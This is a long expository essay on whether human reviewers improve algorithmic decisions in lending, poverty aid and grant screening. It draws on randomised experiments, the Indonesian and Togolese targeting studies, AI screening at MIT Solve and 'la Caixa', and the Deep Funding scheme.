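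The results for SCHUFA and Uber are consistent. The agency's decision about Lena can count as automated while the bank's counts as human, even though both led to the same refusal. The finding about the agency helps her more, because it lets her make the agency explain the score. Once she learns about the house moves, she can go back to the bank with an argument.

Under British law, Lena gets the safeguards for automated decisions, including the right to contest the refusal, only if the officer's involvement was not meaningful, even though the refusal is equally wrong either way. A bank could therefore reduce its customers' rights by having staff review files a little more carefully, but not carefully enough to catch the mistakes. Giving everyone a way to contest a serious refusal, whether or not it was automated, would solve this problem.

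Under the American standard, the officer should have trusted his own judgment, and Lena would have got her van. But he sees only bank statements, and the score may reflect unpaid debts elsewhere that they don't show. If he trusted his instincts about every low scorer, he would also lend to some people who could not repay. Whether the bank's decisions improved overall would depend on how often he was right when he disagreed with the score.

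Full compliance might not help Lena either. Suppose the agency starts disclosing its factors, and the officer sees that she has moved four times. He considers this carefully, decides for himself that people who move often are unreliable, and refuses her. His decision is as wrong as before, even though he has authority, understanding and a view of his own.

The ICO predicts in its impact assessment that its guidance will reduce harm, but it has put off deciding how to monitor the results until the guidance is final. Testing that prediction would require comparing reviewers' decisions with those the software would have made alone, and finding out which applicants should have received the money. Counting the organisations that meet the legal test would not be enough.

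## Trials of human judgement in lending and poverty aid

Organisations can rarely check whether their reviewers improve on the software. In lending and poverty aid, researchers can test this with experiments that choose at random who may change a formula's recommendation. They then see who repays, or visit households to find out how poor they are.

The lending experiments measure wrongful awards much better than wrongful refusals. An unpaid loan shows that the lender made a mistake, but nobody learns whether a refused applicant would have repaid.

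### Lenders who could move a slider

Companies often let business customers pay after delivery, which makes the seller a lender. *Machine + Man* (Costello, Down and Mehta, 2019) reports a randomised experiment with 428 of these lenders, who had nearly 500,000 customers in total. All the lenders used Credit2B, a service whose neural network predicted whether each customer would pay on time and recommended a credit limit.

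At the end of November 2018, half of the lenders, chosen at random, got a slider on their screens. It started at the recommended limit, and they could move it up or down if they had expertise or private information about the customer. The other half saw no change. Neither group knew about the experiment.

The gap between the credit that lenders gave and the credit the model recommended grew 18% more in the slider group than in the control group. Over the next two months, late payment fell by 13% more among the slider group's customers than among the control group's. Their average rating from Experian, a separate credit agency, also rose nearly three points more on a 100-point scale. Total lending hardly changed, so the lenders moved credit from some customers to others.

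The slider helped mainly with private companies that had no account on Facebook, LinkedIn or Twitter, where the model had the least information. For companies listed on a stock market, and for private ones that used social media, the slider group did no better than the control group.

Private information would explain this pattern. Suppose a timber merchant supplies 100 joinery workshops, all with the same middling score. The model predicts that 20 of them will pay late but can't identify which. The merchant knows from their orders that ten have just won large contracts, and nine of those ten will pay on time. If she raises their limits and lowers everyone else's, 10% of the customers with higher limits pay late, compared with 21% of the others. She can achieve this with useful information that the model lacks about a few workshops, even if she is no better than the model at judging workshops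 in general.

The lenders' notes support this explanation. They recorded a comment about the customer in 18% of the cases with larger adjustments, but in only 6% of those with smaller ones. In one comment, a customer promised to pay eventually because the lender had offered generous terms from the beginning. A credit model would be very unlikely to have that information.

The lenders made many small cuts and fewer but much larger increases, and they shifted credit towards customers with lower scores. They seem to have gained more by spotting good customers whom the machine had underrated than by stopping it from paying the wrong person, which is how people usually picture a human reviewer's job.

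The experiment compares more human discretion with less, because even before the slider appeared, the credit that lenders gave differed from the recommendation by about half on average. It therefore does not show how the machine would have done without humans. Two months is also a short time to judge a loan portfolio, and Costello sat on Credit2B's advisory board.

The results for customers with many suppliers are harder to interpret. In the 2019 paper, slider lenders had more trouble with late payment among these customers, but their sales orders grew faster overall. They may have knowingly accepted more risk to win business, which would be a mistake only if avoiding late payment was their sole aim. The summary of the published version, *Machine plus man* (2020), describes the slider's effects as more pronounced in competitive markets. The researchers had not registered their subgroups in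 advance, so these findings are best treated as suggestive.

### People who saw only what the formula saw

*The Principles and Limits of Algorithm-in-the-Loop Decision Making* describes a March 2019 experiment in which Green and Chen gave a similar task to people with no private information. They recruited 732 participants through Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small tasks for pay. Each participant read 40 short profiles of real borrowers and estimated the chance that each had defaulted. More accurate estimates earned a larger bonus, up to $2 in total.

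An estimate *p* scored 1 − (*p* − *y*)², where *y* is 1 if the borrower defaulted and 0 if she repaid. A perfect estimate scores 1, and an estimate of 50% always scores 0.75. The table gives average scores for the model alone and for four of the six groups.

| What participants saw | Average score |
|---|---|
| The profile only | 0.757 |
| The profile and the model's estimate | 0.802 |
| The profile first, then the model's estimate after making their own | 0.813 |
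| The profile and the model's estimate, then the true outcome after each answer | 0.779 |
| The model alone, with no participant | 0.823 |

Participants who saw the model's advice were more accurate than those who didn't, but less accurate than the model alone. They did best when they committed to an estimate before seeing the advice. They also seem to have learned from this process, because their first estimates (0.799) were better than those of people who never saw the model. Telling participants the true outcome made their estimates worse. After seeing whether a borrower defaulted or repaid, many began to answer 0% or 100%, which scores very badly when wrong.

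Answering 30% for every borrower, without reading any profiles, would have beaten most participants. About 26% of the borrowers in the sample defaulted, so this strategy would have scored about 0.806, slightly better than the group that saw the model's estimate beside each profile. Participants probably needed a sense of how common default was more than insight into individual borrowers.

Confident participants were no more accurate than hesitant ones, and in two of the groups they were less accurate. Participants also could not tell how accurate the model had been on the cases they saw. One group got an explanation of which facts had raised or lowered the model's estimate. Among participants judging loans, only this group relied more on the model when it was more accurate, but the explanations did not improve their overall performance.

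These results look like the opposite of Costello's, and the participants' lack of lending experience must explain part of the difference. But the profiles also contained exactly the seven facts that the model used, such as income, credit score and loan size. An experienced banker with the same profile could have added only a better way of weighing those facts, and statistical models are good at weighing a few facts consistently.

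The loan data did not record race, so Green and Chen studied racial bias with 1,156 other participants, who estimated whether criminal defendants would miss their trial or be rearrested before it. The defendants' profiles included race, which the model ignored. Some participants saw the model's estimate alongside the profile. When the model rated a defendant as riskier than people would have on their own, these participants moved 50% of the way to its estimate if the defendant was Black, but only 12% if the defendant was white. This gap of 38 percentage points shrank to seven when participants had to make their own estimate first. Information that the model lacks can therefore make a reviewer's judgement worse if it feeds a prejudice.

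Advice may also change what people are trying to achieve. Green and Chen (2020), in *Algorithmic Risk Assessments Can Alter Human Decision-Making Processes in High-Stakes Government Contexts*, tested this with 2,140 members of the public who made simulated government decisions. Participants gave more weight to risk when they saw a risk score. For instance, a public loan scheme for home repairs exists partly to help people with leaking roofs, but a loan officer who sees a default score at the top of every file may predict default better and still lend less to those people.

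### Professional loan officers

Professionals can also do worse than an algorithm. *Rise of the Machines* reports a randomised experiment in car lending, in which an algorithm's loans earned 10.2% more profit and had a 6.8% lower default rate than loans made through the usual human process. The two did about equally well on simple, low-risk loans, but humans did much worse than the algorithm on riskier and more complex loans, where experience might seem most valuable.

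The gap was wider at points in the process where the underwriters' interests were more likely to conflict with the lender's. For example, an underwriter who depends on a car dealer for business might be tempted to approve a shaky loan. She could know more about the buyer than the algorithm does and still make a worse decision, because her goals differ from the lender's. The experiment compared two complete processes, so it doesn't show what would have happened if underwriters had reviewed the algorithm's decisions.

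At a small-business lender in the Chinese province of Zhejiang, humans alone made lending decisions from 2016 to 2020, AI alone made them from 2021 to mid-2023, and loan officers have since made them with AI recommendations, according to *The value of Man in AI and Man*, a presentation about the company. Chen, Cheng and colleagues (2025), in *The Value of Man in AI + Man*, found that the officers added more profit when they used more soft information, meaning facts that don't fit easily into a standard form. The officers' comments mention facts such as family support, business prospects and the reason for a lawsuit, according to *Discussion*, a set of slides about the study. The officers added less profit where their interests conflicted with the company's.

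This agrees with Costello's result and comes from a different country and kind of lending, but it is weaker evidence about causes. Soft information was not assigned at random, and officers may have gathered more of it for loans that were already more promising.

More recently, ASU News' *Keeping tabs on the algorithm* (2026) describes a field experiment by Tian Lu at Arizona State University, in which loan officers made more accurate and fairer decisions when encouraged to evaluate AI recommendations critically instead of accepting them automatically. If the officers had only become more suspicious, they would also have rejected good advice, so the improvement suggests they had useful knowledge they had not been applying.

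A human can also make advice more persuasive without making it better. *My Advisor, Her AI and Me* (Yang, Bauer and colleagues, 2025), a study conducted with a large European savings bank, compared investment advice from an AI alone with advice from an AI and a human banker who had the final say. The banker's involvement did not reduce the quality of the advice, and customers were more likely to follow it. They did not think the banker had improved the advice, so a human's involvement apparently made it more appealing for other reasons. Customers in this experiment benefited from following the advice, but if it had been poor, the banker's involvement could have led more of them to lose money.

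Most of the advice in these lending studies was a number or a simple recommendation. A language model can also give reasons for its recommendation, which a reviewer can check but which may persuade her when the recommendation is wrong. An experiment at MIT Solve, a programme that funds social ventures, tested this with grant applications.

### What villagers mean by poor

Loan officers and their employers at least agree that borrowers should repay. In poverty aid, people may disagree about who ought to receive the money. In *Targeting the Poor* (2012), Vivi Alatas and colleagues describe a trial in 640 Indonesian villages, where the poorest households were to receive a small one-off payment. The researchers randomly assigned each village one of three methods:

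- **A formula.** Officials recorded each household's assets, such as the materials of its house, and a formula used them to predict how much the household consumed. Economists call this a proxy means test.
- **Community ranking.** Villagers met and ranked every household from richest to poorest.
- **A hybrid.** Villagers ranked the households, and the formula then chose among those near the bottom.

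The researchers had separately surveyed what households consumed, and counted a household as poor if it consumed less than $2 per person per day, adjusted for local prices. By this standard the formula misclassified about 30% of households, and the other two methods about 33%. The extra mistakes seem to have mainly involved households near the poverty line, because villagers did at least as well as the formula at finding the very poorest. Capture by local elites did not explain the difference.

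Villagers nevertheless preferred community ranking, which led to about 60% fewer complaints than the formula. Nowak (2026), in *AllotNet*, describes this kind of targeting as trading accuracy for legitimacy. But whether the villagers lost any accuracy depends on what they were trying to measure. They seemed to share an idea of poverty that took into account a household's ability to earn as well as its current consumption.

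Two households might both consume $2.10 per person per day. One is a widow selling her goats to buy food, and the other is a young couple with steady jobs saving for a motorbike. A consumption test places both just above the poverty line, so a payment to the widow would count as a wrongful award. Her neighbours know that the goats will run out, and they might reasonably rank her among the poorest people in the village.

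The villagers did have private information, but using it to pursue a goal that the test did not measure could not improve their score. The village's view may still be wrong, because a meeting can overlook a family that nobody likes and most people may be satisfied with the result. A programme therefore has to define poverty before it can tell whether human judgement improved its choices.

The hybrid's results also suggest that a human and a formula do not necessarily correct each other's mistakes. The hybrid was no more accurate than community ranking, even though it involved more work. The formula could choose only among the households that villagers had placed near the bottom, so it could not select a poor family whom the meeting had ranked too high.

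### Togo's phone records and the alternatives

An error rate of 30% means little unless it is compared with the alternatives. During the COVID-19 pandemic, Togo's Novissi programme sent people money through their mobile phones. For part of the programme, a machine learning model used phone records to estimate who was poor, aiming to reach the poorest 29%. According to Nowak, who cites the original evaluation, the deployed model missed 53% of eligible rural households.

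Out of 1,000 households, 290 would be eligible. The table shows how many eligible households each method would miss if it paid 290 households. The random draw is an added benchmark, and the other rates are Nowak's.

| Method | Share of eligible households missed | Number missed out of 290 |
|---|---|---|
| Random draw | 71% | 206 |
| The government's options for choosing by area | 55–67% | 160–194 |
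| Phone records, as deployed | 53% | 154 |
| A fully calibrated proxy means test | About 37% | 107 |

The phone model was clearly worse than a good proxy means test, but the test would have required a detailed national register of households, which Togo did not have. The phone model missed between six and 40 fewer eligible households than choosing by area, which the government could have done. The figure of 37% may also be optimistic. Nowak cites a review of 42 poverty programmes in 25 countries, in which every programme missed at least 44% of the people it was meant to reach.

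Better information also costs money that could have gone to poor households. If each payment is $50 and visiting a household costs $4, visiting all 1,000 would use the money for 80 payments, leaving enough to pay 210 households. If 63% of them were eligible, as in the table's last row, the programme would reach 132 eligible households. The phone model reached 136 without visiting anyone. These costs are made up, and the means test would probably choose a little more accurately with fewer payments to make. But the same calculation applies to human reviewers, whose salaries may come from the same budget.

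Nowak proposes that aid software be allowed to build a queue for human review but not to reject anyone by itself. This rule offers less protection than it seems to when the budget is fixed. If there is enough money for 290 households, the household in 900th place will get nothing, even though neither the software nor a person has formally rejected it.

### Why two reviews doubt human oversight

*The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms* (Green, 2022) examined 41 laws, guidelines and other policy documents from around the world. Of these, 20 restrict decisions made solely by software, 14 stress human discretion and 7 require human involvement to be "meaningful". Green argues that all three approaches assume people can catch an algorithm's mistakes, and that most evidence suggests they can't do so reliably.

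Some of that evidence comes from real decisions. London police who used live facial recognition judged its matches correct about three times as often as they were. American judges made the opposite mistake, often rejecting an algorithm's recommendation to release a defendant before trial. Several studies found that judges were also harsher on Black defendants than on white defendants with the same score.

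Green's larger concern is that weak oversight makes bad software easier to adopt. An agency that promises human review can deflect questions about whether its algorithm works, and can blame mistakes on the employee who failed to catch them. He would require an agency to justify in writing why it needs the algorithm and to give evidence that its proposed oversight works. The agency could use the algorithm only after public review and approval.

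Costello's lenders improved on a machine's recommendations, which is evidence against the strongest reading of Green's argument. But his policy argument depends only on the weaker claim that oversight cannot be assumed to work, and a success among lenders with their own money at stake is little evidence that staff in an overworked benefits office would do as well. Green complained that none of the policies defined "meaningful" oversight. Some regulators have become more specific since 2022, and the ICO's draft guidance now sets out criteria. Green would still want evidence that reviewers who meet those criteria make better decisions.

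The Togo case shows a weakness in his proposal to keep an algorithm out of a decision unless there is good evidence that it improves human decisions and that oversight works. In an emergency, there may be no time to gather that evidence, and the older method may be worse than the untested algorithm. Agencies should also have to show that the older method works.

*When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (2024), by Michelle Vaccaro, Abdullah Almaatouq and Thomas Malone, is a meta-analysis of 106 experiments with 370 measured effects. On average, a human and an AI together performed 0.23 standard deviations worse than whichever of them was better alone, but still better than the human alone. Green and Chen found the same pattern in their loan experiment.

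Combining humans with an AI tended to improve on both when the humans were better at the task, but tended to do worse than the AI alone when the AI was better. Combinations also did worse on decisions, such as classifying a case, than on creating something new, and nearly all allocation systems help with decisions.

The experiments in the meta-analysis date from 2020 to mid-2023, so newer AI systems will have surpassed many of those tested. Many experiments also gave the human and the AI the same information, so the meta-analysis may underestimate people who know an applicant or a village.

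### When an override is likely to help

If all mistakes are equally serious, a reviewer of yes-or-no recommendations reduces errors when more than half of her overrides are right. If she overrides 40 recommendations out of 1,000 and 26 of them are right, she leaves 12 fewer mistakes than the software would have made alone. An organisation can therefore estimate her effect on errors by having experts re-examine the 40 files she overrode instead of all 1,000.

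The threshold changes if a wrongful refusal again counts as much as five wrongful awards. Overturning the software's refusal then reduces harm if the reviewer is right more than one time in six, but overturning an award reduces harm only if she is right more than five times in six. Unless the budget is fixed, it would make sense to let reviewers approve people on fairly modest evidence and require much stronger evidence to refuse someone the software would have paid.

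A bank can easily see whether borrowers repaid when its officers approved them against the software's advice, but not whether applicants refused against that advice would have repaid. To find out, it could lend to a small random sample of those refused applicants anyway and accept some losses.

Before it has any such results, an organisation should ask what information its reviewers have that the formula lacks. Costello's lenders had dealt with their customers, and the Polish job centre clerks had interviewed the people they were profiling. A reviewer who reads only the data the software has already scored has no such advantage. Asking reviewers to write down the fact behind each override would help to show whether they are adding information. For example, an officer who refuses a loan because of a late payment that the score already includes may be counting it twice.

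A reviewer's private knowledge helps less when the reviewer has a different goal from the programme, as the car lending experiment suggests. It helps most when the software has little data. A bank might therefore gain more from an officer who visits 20 new businesses with no credit history than from one who rereads the files of 200 established customers.

Reviewers must also be free to leave a recommendation unchanged. The slider started at the machine's figure, and a lender who knew nothing special about a customer could leave it there. If an organisation set a target for overrides, say 5% of all cases, to prove its reviewers were independent, they would have to change recommendations at random once they ran out of cases they knew something about.

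## Grant applications screened by AI and confirmed by people

Costello's lenders could raise or lower a credit limit, but reviewers at the "la Caixa" Foundation, a large Spanish charity, only decide whether to reject research proposals that software marks as weak. The foundation's calls for biomedical research attract more than 600 proposals, and it funds 25 to 33 of them. Three outside experts used to assess every proposal, including some that were easy to reject, so since 2023 the foundation has used AI to pick out the weakest before the experts start.

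### Two people for each flagged proposal

*Funding by Algorithm*, a handbook for research funders by Newman-Griffis, Woods and colleagues (2025), describes how the system works. The foundation trains language models on proposals from previous years and the scores that experts gave them. The models receive the scientific text but no personal data or information about the team's research background. Three algorithms then estimate how likely each new proposal is to be funded. If they give it a poor chance, two people review it, and the foundation rejects it only if both are fairly sure that it isn't good enough. The foundation tells applicants about the system and lets them opt out.

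The models predict what past reviewers would have thought, not whether the research is good. A proposal unlike anything the foundation has funded before may therefore score badly even if it is excellent, and the foundation keeps people in the process to avoid losing such proposals.

The AI's assessment affects how much scrutiny a proposal gets. If the AI passes a weak proposal, three experts will probably reject it, and the mistake wastes a few hours of their time. Only two people can restore a strong proposal that the AI flags, and they probably know it was flagged, which could make them suspicious of it. The British benefits department mixes low-risk requests into its staff's files to avoid this suspicion, but the handbook mentions nothing similar at "la Caixa".

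Asking two people instead of one helps most if they judge separately. Suppose each would wrongly reject an excellent flagged proposal 20% of the time. If their mistakes are unrelated, both will reject it only 4% of the time. If the flag sways them in the same way, both could reject it as often as 20% of the time.

In a pilot, this process rejected 86 proposals, one of which still won funding, presumably because the usual expert review was running alongside. That is 99% accuracy, but almost any rejection is correct when about 95% of proposals fail. If 30 of 600 proposals are winners, a random selection of 86 would contain about four of them on average, and one or none about one time in 20. The result is encouraging, but the pilot was small. Both reviewers had also agreed to reject the winning proposal, even though it was the kind of unusual proposal they are there to rescue.

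The handbook doesn't report how many proposals the algorithms flagged or how many the reviewers rescued, so it's unclear how much the reviewers contributed. They would have rescued four proposals if the algorithms flagged 90, and 114 if the algorithms flagged 200.

Rescuing proposals also uses up time the system is meant to save. Each rejection takes two reviews instead of three, so 86 rejections save 86 reviews. Each rescued proposal presumably goes on to the three experts, for a total of five reviews instead of three, so 43 rescues would cancel the whole saving. The foundation therefore saves much time only if people rescue few proposals or review flagged ones faster than the experts would.

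They may be tempted to do both. Wharton's *When Better AI Makes Oversight Harder* describes research by Hamsa Bastani and Gérard Cachon, who argue that people become harder and more expensive to motivate as the AI they oversee becomes more reliable. A reviewer who had confirmed those 86 flags without opening a file would have made one mistake.

Now that the system is live, the foundation is unlikely to notice such mistakes, because a proposal that two people reject never reaches the experts. The foundation also retrains the models every year on new data. If that data counts the rejected proposals as failures, the models will partly learn from their own flags. The foundation could check for both problems by sending the experts a few rejected proposals each year without telling them which ones were rejected.

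### Automatic rejections at MIT Solve

In its first year of AI screening, MIT Solve used a tool that estimated how likely each application to its Global Challenges was to pass the first round, then sorted it into "Pass", "Fail" or "To Review". According to MIT Solve's *Did AI Get It Right?*, staff had to decide only on the "To Review" applications, so an application could fail without anyone reading it.

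Staff later audited 80 applications that the tool had passed or failed, and agreed with its decision on 70. In eight of the ten disagreements, the tool had passed an application that staff failed, which is the safer mistake because later reviewers can still reject it. In the other two, the tool had failed an application that staff passed, but after a second look they decided the tool had been right about one. The other was a mistaken rejection, although reviewers thought the application would not have reached the semi-finals.

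One mistaken rejection is hard to interpret because MIT Solve doesn't say how many of the 80 were rejections. If half were, the error rate was one in 40, or 2.5%. But with a sample that small, the true rate could plausibly be as high as about 13%.

Staff rejected most of the applications in the "To Review" group, from 59% in the economic prosperity challenge to 73% in health. Only 3% of the group reached the semi-finals, and under 1% became finalists or winners. MIT Solve is therefore considering letting the tool reject more applications by itself, which would probably exclude few winners. But staff passed 41% of the "To Review" applications in economic prosperity, so a much stricter cut-off would also exclude many that people thought deserved a closer look. The applications that staff passed had higher scores on average, which suggests that MIT Solve could raise the cut-off a little without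 losing many of them.

The tool was better at rejecting applications than at explaining why. When both the tool and people had failed an application, reviewers found at least one of the tool's listed reasons wrong 53% of the time. The mistakes were usually about how well the idea fitted the challenge or how it used technology. Reviewers judged 63% of the tool's written rationales clear and accurate enough to share with applicants, but MIT Solve says it isn't ready to use them as feedback. A wrong reason could lead a rejected inventor to spend a year fixing a part of her project that already worked.

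### A recommendation with or without reasons

A faulty rationale can also mislead a reviewer who sees it before deciding. *The Narrative AI Advantage* (Lane, Boussioux and colleagues, 2025) reports a field experiment that tested this on 48 applications to MIT Solve's 2024 health challenge.

The screeners were 72 experts (MIT Solve employees, sponsors or reviewers) and 156 members of the wider community. They decided whether each application was good enough for the next round, using a rubric with both objective and subjective criteria. GPT-4, a language model from OpenAI, had already recommended passing or failing each application and named the criteria behind any recommendation to fail.

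The researchers gave each screener randomly chosen applications and randomly assigned them to two of three conditions: no AI, GPT-4's recommendation alone, or the recommendation with a written rationale. The screeners made 3,002 decisions in total, or about 13 each.

Screeners who saw a recommendation from GPT-4, with or without reasons, were nine percentage points more likely to fail an application than those who worked alone. The effect of the reasons depended on what GPT-4 recommended. The researchers also tracked mouse clicks to see how closely screeners looked at recommendations to fail an application.

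| GPT-4's recommendation | What adding a rationale changed | What screeners who clicked more did |
|---|---|---|
| Pass | No difference | Not reported |
| Fail on objective criteria | No difference | Overrode the AI more often, especially if they saw a rationale |
| Fail on subjective criteria | Screeners followed it 12 percentage points more often | Agreed with the AI more often, especially if they saw no rationale |

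The bottom-right result comes from *The Narrative AI Advantage* (Lane, Boussioux and colleagues, 2024), an earlier version of the paper. The difference between the two kinds of criteria makes sense if screeners use a rationale as something to check. A screener who reads "The team has no working prototype" can look in the application, where she may find a photograph of one, but she has nothing to look up if she reads "The idea is not very original." Aghion and Tirole's distinction between verifiable information and a bare suggestion applies here too, because an opinion is still a bare suggestion even when it fills a paragraph.

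The clicks are weaker evidence than the rest because the researchers didn't assign them at random. A screener who already disagreed with GPT-4 may have clicked more to find support for her view.

Expertise apparently gave no protection, since the effects were similar for experts and non-experts. Ayoubi, Boussioux and colleagues (2024) also found, in a conference version titled *The Narrative AI Advantage*, that rationales swayed subjective assessments at every level of expertise. In MIT Solve's own, more reassuring summary, *The Future of Grant-Making*, Wagh and Hanna write that seasoned reviewers used the AI selectively, while less experienced ones became more consistent with its help. The definition of an expert may explain part of the disagreement, since sponsors counted as experts even if they had never screened an application. Consistency is also a poor sign of quality here, because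 reviewers who all follow the same recommendation will agree even when it is wrong.

### Better informed or only persuaded

*Narrative AI and the Human-AI Oversight Paradox in Evaluating Early-Stage Innovations* (Lane, Boussioux and colleagues, 2025) compares the quality of decisions in the same experiment. Both groups with AI made better decisions than people working alone. Screeners who saw the AI's rationales followed its recommendations more often than those who saw only the recommendations, but their decisions were no better, so the rationales seem only to have made the recommendations more persuasive.

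This result is worse for the rationales than it first appears, because following an AI's advice more often should reduce mistakes if the AI is usually right. Suppose GPT-4 recommends failing 100 applications on subjective grounds and is right about 80 of them. If a rationale makes screeners follow 12 more recommendations, spread evenly across the 100, an average of 9.6 will be right and 2.4 wrong, so screeners should make about seven fewer mistakes. No improvement at all would mean that the extra deference was wrong about as often as it was right. Perhaps GPT-4 was little better than chance on the applications where screeners hesitated, or perhaps its rationales were most persuasive where its recommendations were poor. The experiment may also have been too small to detect a modest improvement, and any measure of a young project's quality rests partly on opinion.

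Screeners were more likely to agree with GPT-4's recommendation when its rationale was persuasive and consistent across the criteria. Neither quality is much evidence that the recommendation is correct, because a language model can write a coherent case for a bad one. Lane and colleagues also stress that the rationale is not a record of how GPT-4 reached its recommendation. The model produces both the rationale and the recommendation by the same process of generating plausible text.

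The later paper reports tentative evidence that rationales made screeners reject more unconventional projects with high potential, the kind of mistake "la Caixa" made in its pilot. Deference can also spread bias from an AI's recommendations, as Wilson, Sim and colleagues (2025) found in a résumé-screening experiment reported in *No Thoughts Just AI*. GPT-4 is now an old model, and a current one would probably give better recommendations but might also give more persuasive rationales for its bad ones.

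A funder could show reviewers the AI's reasons on factual points, which they can check, and withhold its opinions until they have written down their own. Nobody has tested this exact arrangement on grant applications, but Green and Chen's participants did best when they made their own estimate before seeing the model's.

### Stanford's tournament

Stanford Impact Labs, which funds research on social problems, came close to this order. It receives over 70 letters of interest a year, and generalist reviewers normally cut them to about 15 before specialists examine them more closely. In its 2025–26 round, it ran this process as usual, then showed AI reports to key decision-makers shortly before they settled the shortlist.

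According to Stanford Impact Labs' *Responsible AI to Accelerate Research Funding*, several AI agents prepared background on each proposal, such as a review of the existing research. Another agent then compared proposals two at a time, chose the stronger and explained why. After more than 1,000 of these comparisons, the lab ranked all the proposals with Elo ratings, a method best known for rating chess players.

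Under Elo, a proposal gains points for a win and drops points for a loss, and it gains more for beating a highly rated opponent. With common chess settings, a proposal rated 1,500 has a 24% chance of beating one rated 1,700. It gains about 24 points if it wins and drops about eight if it loses. Seventy proposals can form 2,415 pairs, so 1,000 matches would cover about two-fifths of them and give each proposal around 29 opponents. Comparing proposals side by side avoids the problem of reviewers giving different scores to work they consider equally good. But a tournament always produces a winner, even if every proposal is weak, so a high rank alone doesn't justify funding a proposal.

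The rankings and reports took two days and cost about $200, compared with about $3,000 for the usual process. The lab also ran the system on more than 200 applications from the previous four years. The system was about as good as the generalist reviewers at identifying the proposals the lab had funded.

This test can't show whether the AI would have chosen better than people. A proposal that the generalists left off the shortlist had little or no chance of funding, so if the AI preferred it, the test would count that as a mistake. The test may also have made the AI look better than it is, since a language model's training data could have included announcements of past awards.

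Staff found that the ranking agreed with many of their own assessments, but they did not simply adopt it. They used the AI's reports to reconsider proposals near the cut-off, where the reports included points that reviewers had missed. Staff later used the reports to find suitable specialists and prepare interview questions. Stanford Impact Labs doesn't say how many shortlisting decisions changed. It suspects that the AI may treat some fields or methods differently, and it can't yet tell whether any difference reflects bias or better judgement. It plans to continue having people review every proposal, which is much easier with 70 letters than with an aid agency's caseload.

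### A queue that rejects nobody

Nowak proposes that in large programmes, aid software may queue households for review but never reject one. He built this rule into AllotNet, his model for deciding which households should receive aid first. A person sets the weights behind the ranking, can veto the model's choices and can ask why a household is ranked where it is. He presents this as a deliberately weaker claim than saying that human oversight fixes the harm algorithms do.

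Nobody has trained AllotNet on real data yet. Nowak generated about 5.6 million simulated sessions in which invented people chose who should receive aid, according to moral preferences he had specified. The model recovered those preferences well, so the method can find people's preferences if they have roughly that form. As he points out, this is not evidence of what real people think. His study's website had recorded only 206 real responses, from 12 people trying it out, and he excluded them all.

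He also tested how the model would distribute an imaginary $12 million among 400,000 simulated households. About 272,500 of them had too little to live on. The planner chose 109,650 of these for help, so about 163,000 would get nothing.

The queue also did not put the households with the strongest claims first. AllotNet gives each household a moral score for the strength of its claim, but the planner selects aid that relieves the most need per dollar. Helping a large family costs more, and the model gives no extra credit for helping more people. Of the 1,000 households with the strongest claims, only 384 received anything. The household ranked 281st by moral score lacked 97% of the money it needed for basic goods and got nothing, while the one ranked 221,544th lacked under 6% and received a $40 package. A reviewer might well believe that the families at the top of the queue were the neediest.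 Nowak says that she has to know otherwise, and that a programme unhappy with this pattern would need to add an explicit fairness rule.

### Reading 100 applications out of 500

The rule has another weakness when reviewers run out of time. Suppose a fund receives 500 applications and its staff can read only 100 before they must spend the budget. Software ranks the applications without rejecting any, and staff read the top 100. Nobody has rejected the application in 101st place, but it has the same chance of an award as if the software had deleted it.

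Whether this matters depends on how good the ranking is. Suppose 60 of the 500 applications deserve money, and the software places 36 of these in the top 80, six in the next 20 and 18 among the remaining 400. The table compares some ways staff could use their time.

| What staff read | Deserving applications read, on average | Chance that they read the one in 400th place |
|---|---|---|
| The top 100 | 42 | 0% |
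| The top 80, plus 20 of the others at random | 37 | 5% |
| 100 at random | 12 | 20% |
| A different 100 each round, in rotation | 12 per round | 100% within five rounds |

Choosing all 100 at random gives everyone an equal chance but ignores a useful ranking. The mixed approach loses about five deserving applications per round, but it gives every applicant a chance, whatever their rank, and lets the fund learn what its software misses. If staff read only the top 100, they will never find out about the 18 deserving applications further down, and they may conclude from the quality of what they read that the software works perfectly.

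Staff would need several rounds to learn much, because a random 20 lower-ranked applications would contain about one deserving application on average, and none about 30% of the time. After five rounds, they would have read 100 and found about six deserving ones, enough for a rough estimate of how many the software misses. If they found far more, the ranking would be poor and they should choose more applications at random.

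Rotation suits a fund with the same applicants every year, such as local choirs, because each would get a proper reading once in five rounds. It doesn't help a family that needs food this month. It also fails if 500 new applications arrive every round and the old ones stay in line, because the backlog then grows by 400 per round. Rotating only the 20 spare places would be even slower, because the other 420 applications would take 21 rounds to read.

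None of these methods gives staff more time, so 400 applications will go unread in each round whichever one the fund uses. The fund could at least tell those applicants that nobody read their work, so they don't mistake their place in the queue for a judgement on its quality.

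## Deep Funding, where people judge a sample and models allocate the rest

Deep Funding is an experiment in paying for free software. A small jury compares some of the candidates, computer models predict what the jury would say about all of them, and the predictions determine how the money is divided. Nobody approves the individual payments, and there is no guarantee that anyone will read a given application.

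The candidates are open-source projects, meaning anyone may use and change their code. They support Ethereum, a public network for digital money and programs. The idea comes from Vitalik Buterin, one of Ethereum's founders, who wants AI to be the engine and humans the steering wheel. In *Deep Funding GG24 Web3 Tooling and Infra Round*, the organisers explain that people make a few careful judgements and use them to select or align AI systems, which then make many more decisions. Supporters call this distilled human judgement.

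Buterin's first argument is that human attention is scarce. An expert who has to approve 3,000 payments will barely glance at most of them, but she could think hard about ten comparisons. If those ten help to choose a good model, her effort improves all 3,000 payments. He also argues that the funder doesn't depend on one company's AI, because anyone may enter a model and models gain influence by matching the jury. But competition between models doesn't protect against a mistake that they share with the jury.

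### From a weight to a payment

*Deep Funding*, by Yeung, Lesaege and Mehta, describes a graph with Ethereum at the top. The main repositories, each holding one project's code, are on the level below, and each repository's dependencies, the other people's code it relies on, are below it. Every link has a weight, and the weights under each parent sum to one, so a larger share for one project means less for the others. Each main repository also has an originality score, the share of the credit due to its own work. The Brave browser might score 0.2, because it builds on Google's Chromium.

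The organisers' update gives go-ethereum, a program for running the network, a weight of 3.1% in a $350,000 round, or $10,850. If its originality were 0.8, it would keep $8,680 and pass on $2,170 to its dependencies. The main repositories with listed dependencies have about 44 each, so an average dependency of go-ethereum would get about $49.

Jurors set the standard by comparing two repositories at a time. They say which has been more valuable to Ethereum and how many times more valuable.

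### Scoring one comparison

Suppose a juror says that B deserves three times as much as A, and a model gives them weights of *a* and *b*. Under a squared log-ratio penalty, the model scores

(ln(*b*/*a*) − ln 3)².

Weights of 0.2 and 0.6 score 0, the best possible score. Weights of 0.4 and 0.4 score (ln 3)², or 1.21. Only the ratio matters, so 0.02 and 0.06 would also score 0. The contest averages this penalty over all the comparisons, and the entry with the lowest average wins.

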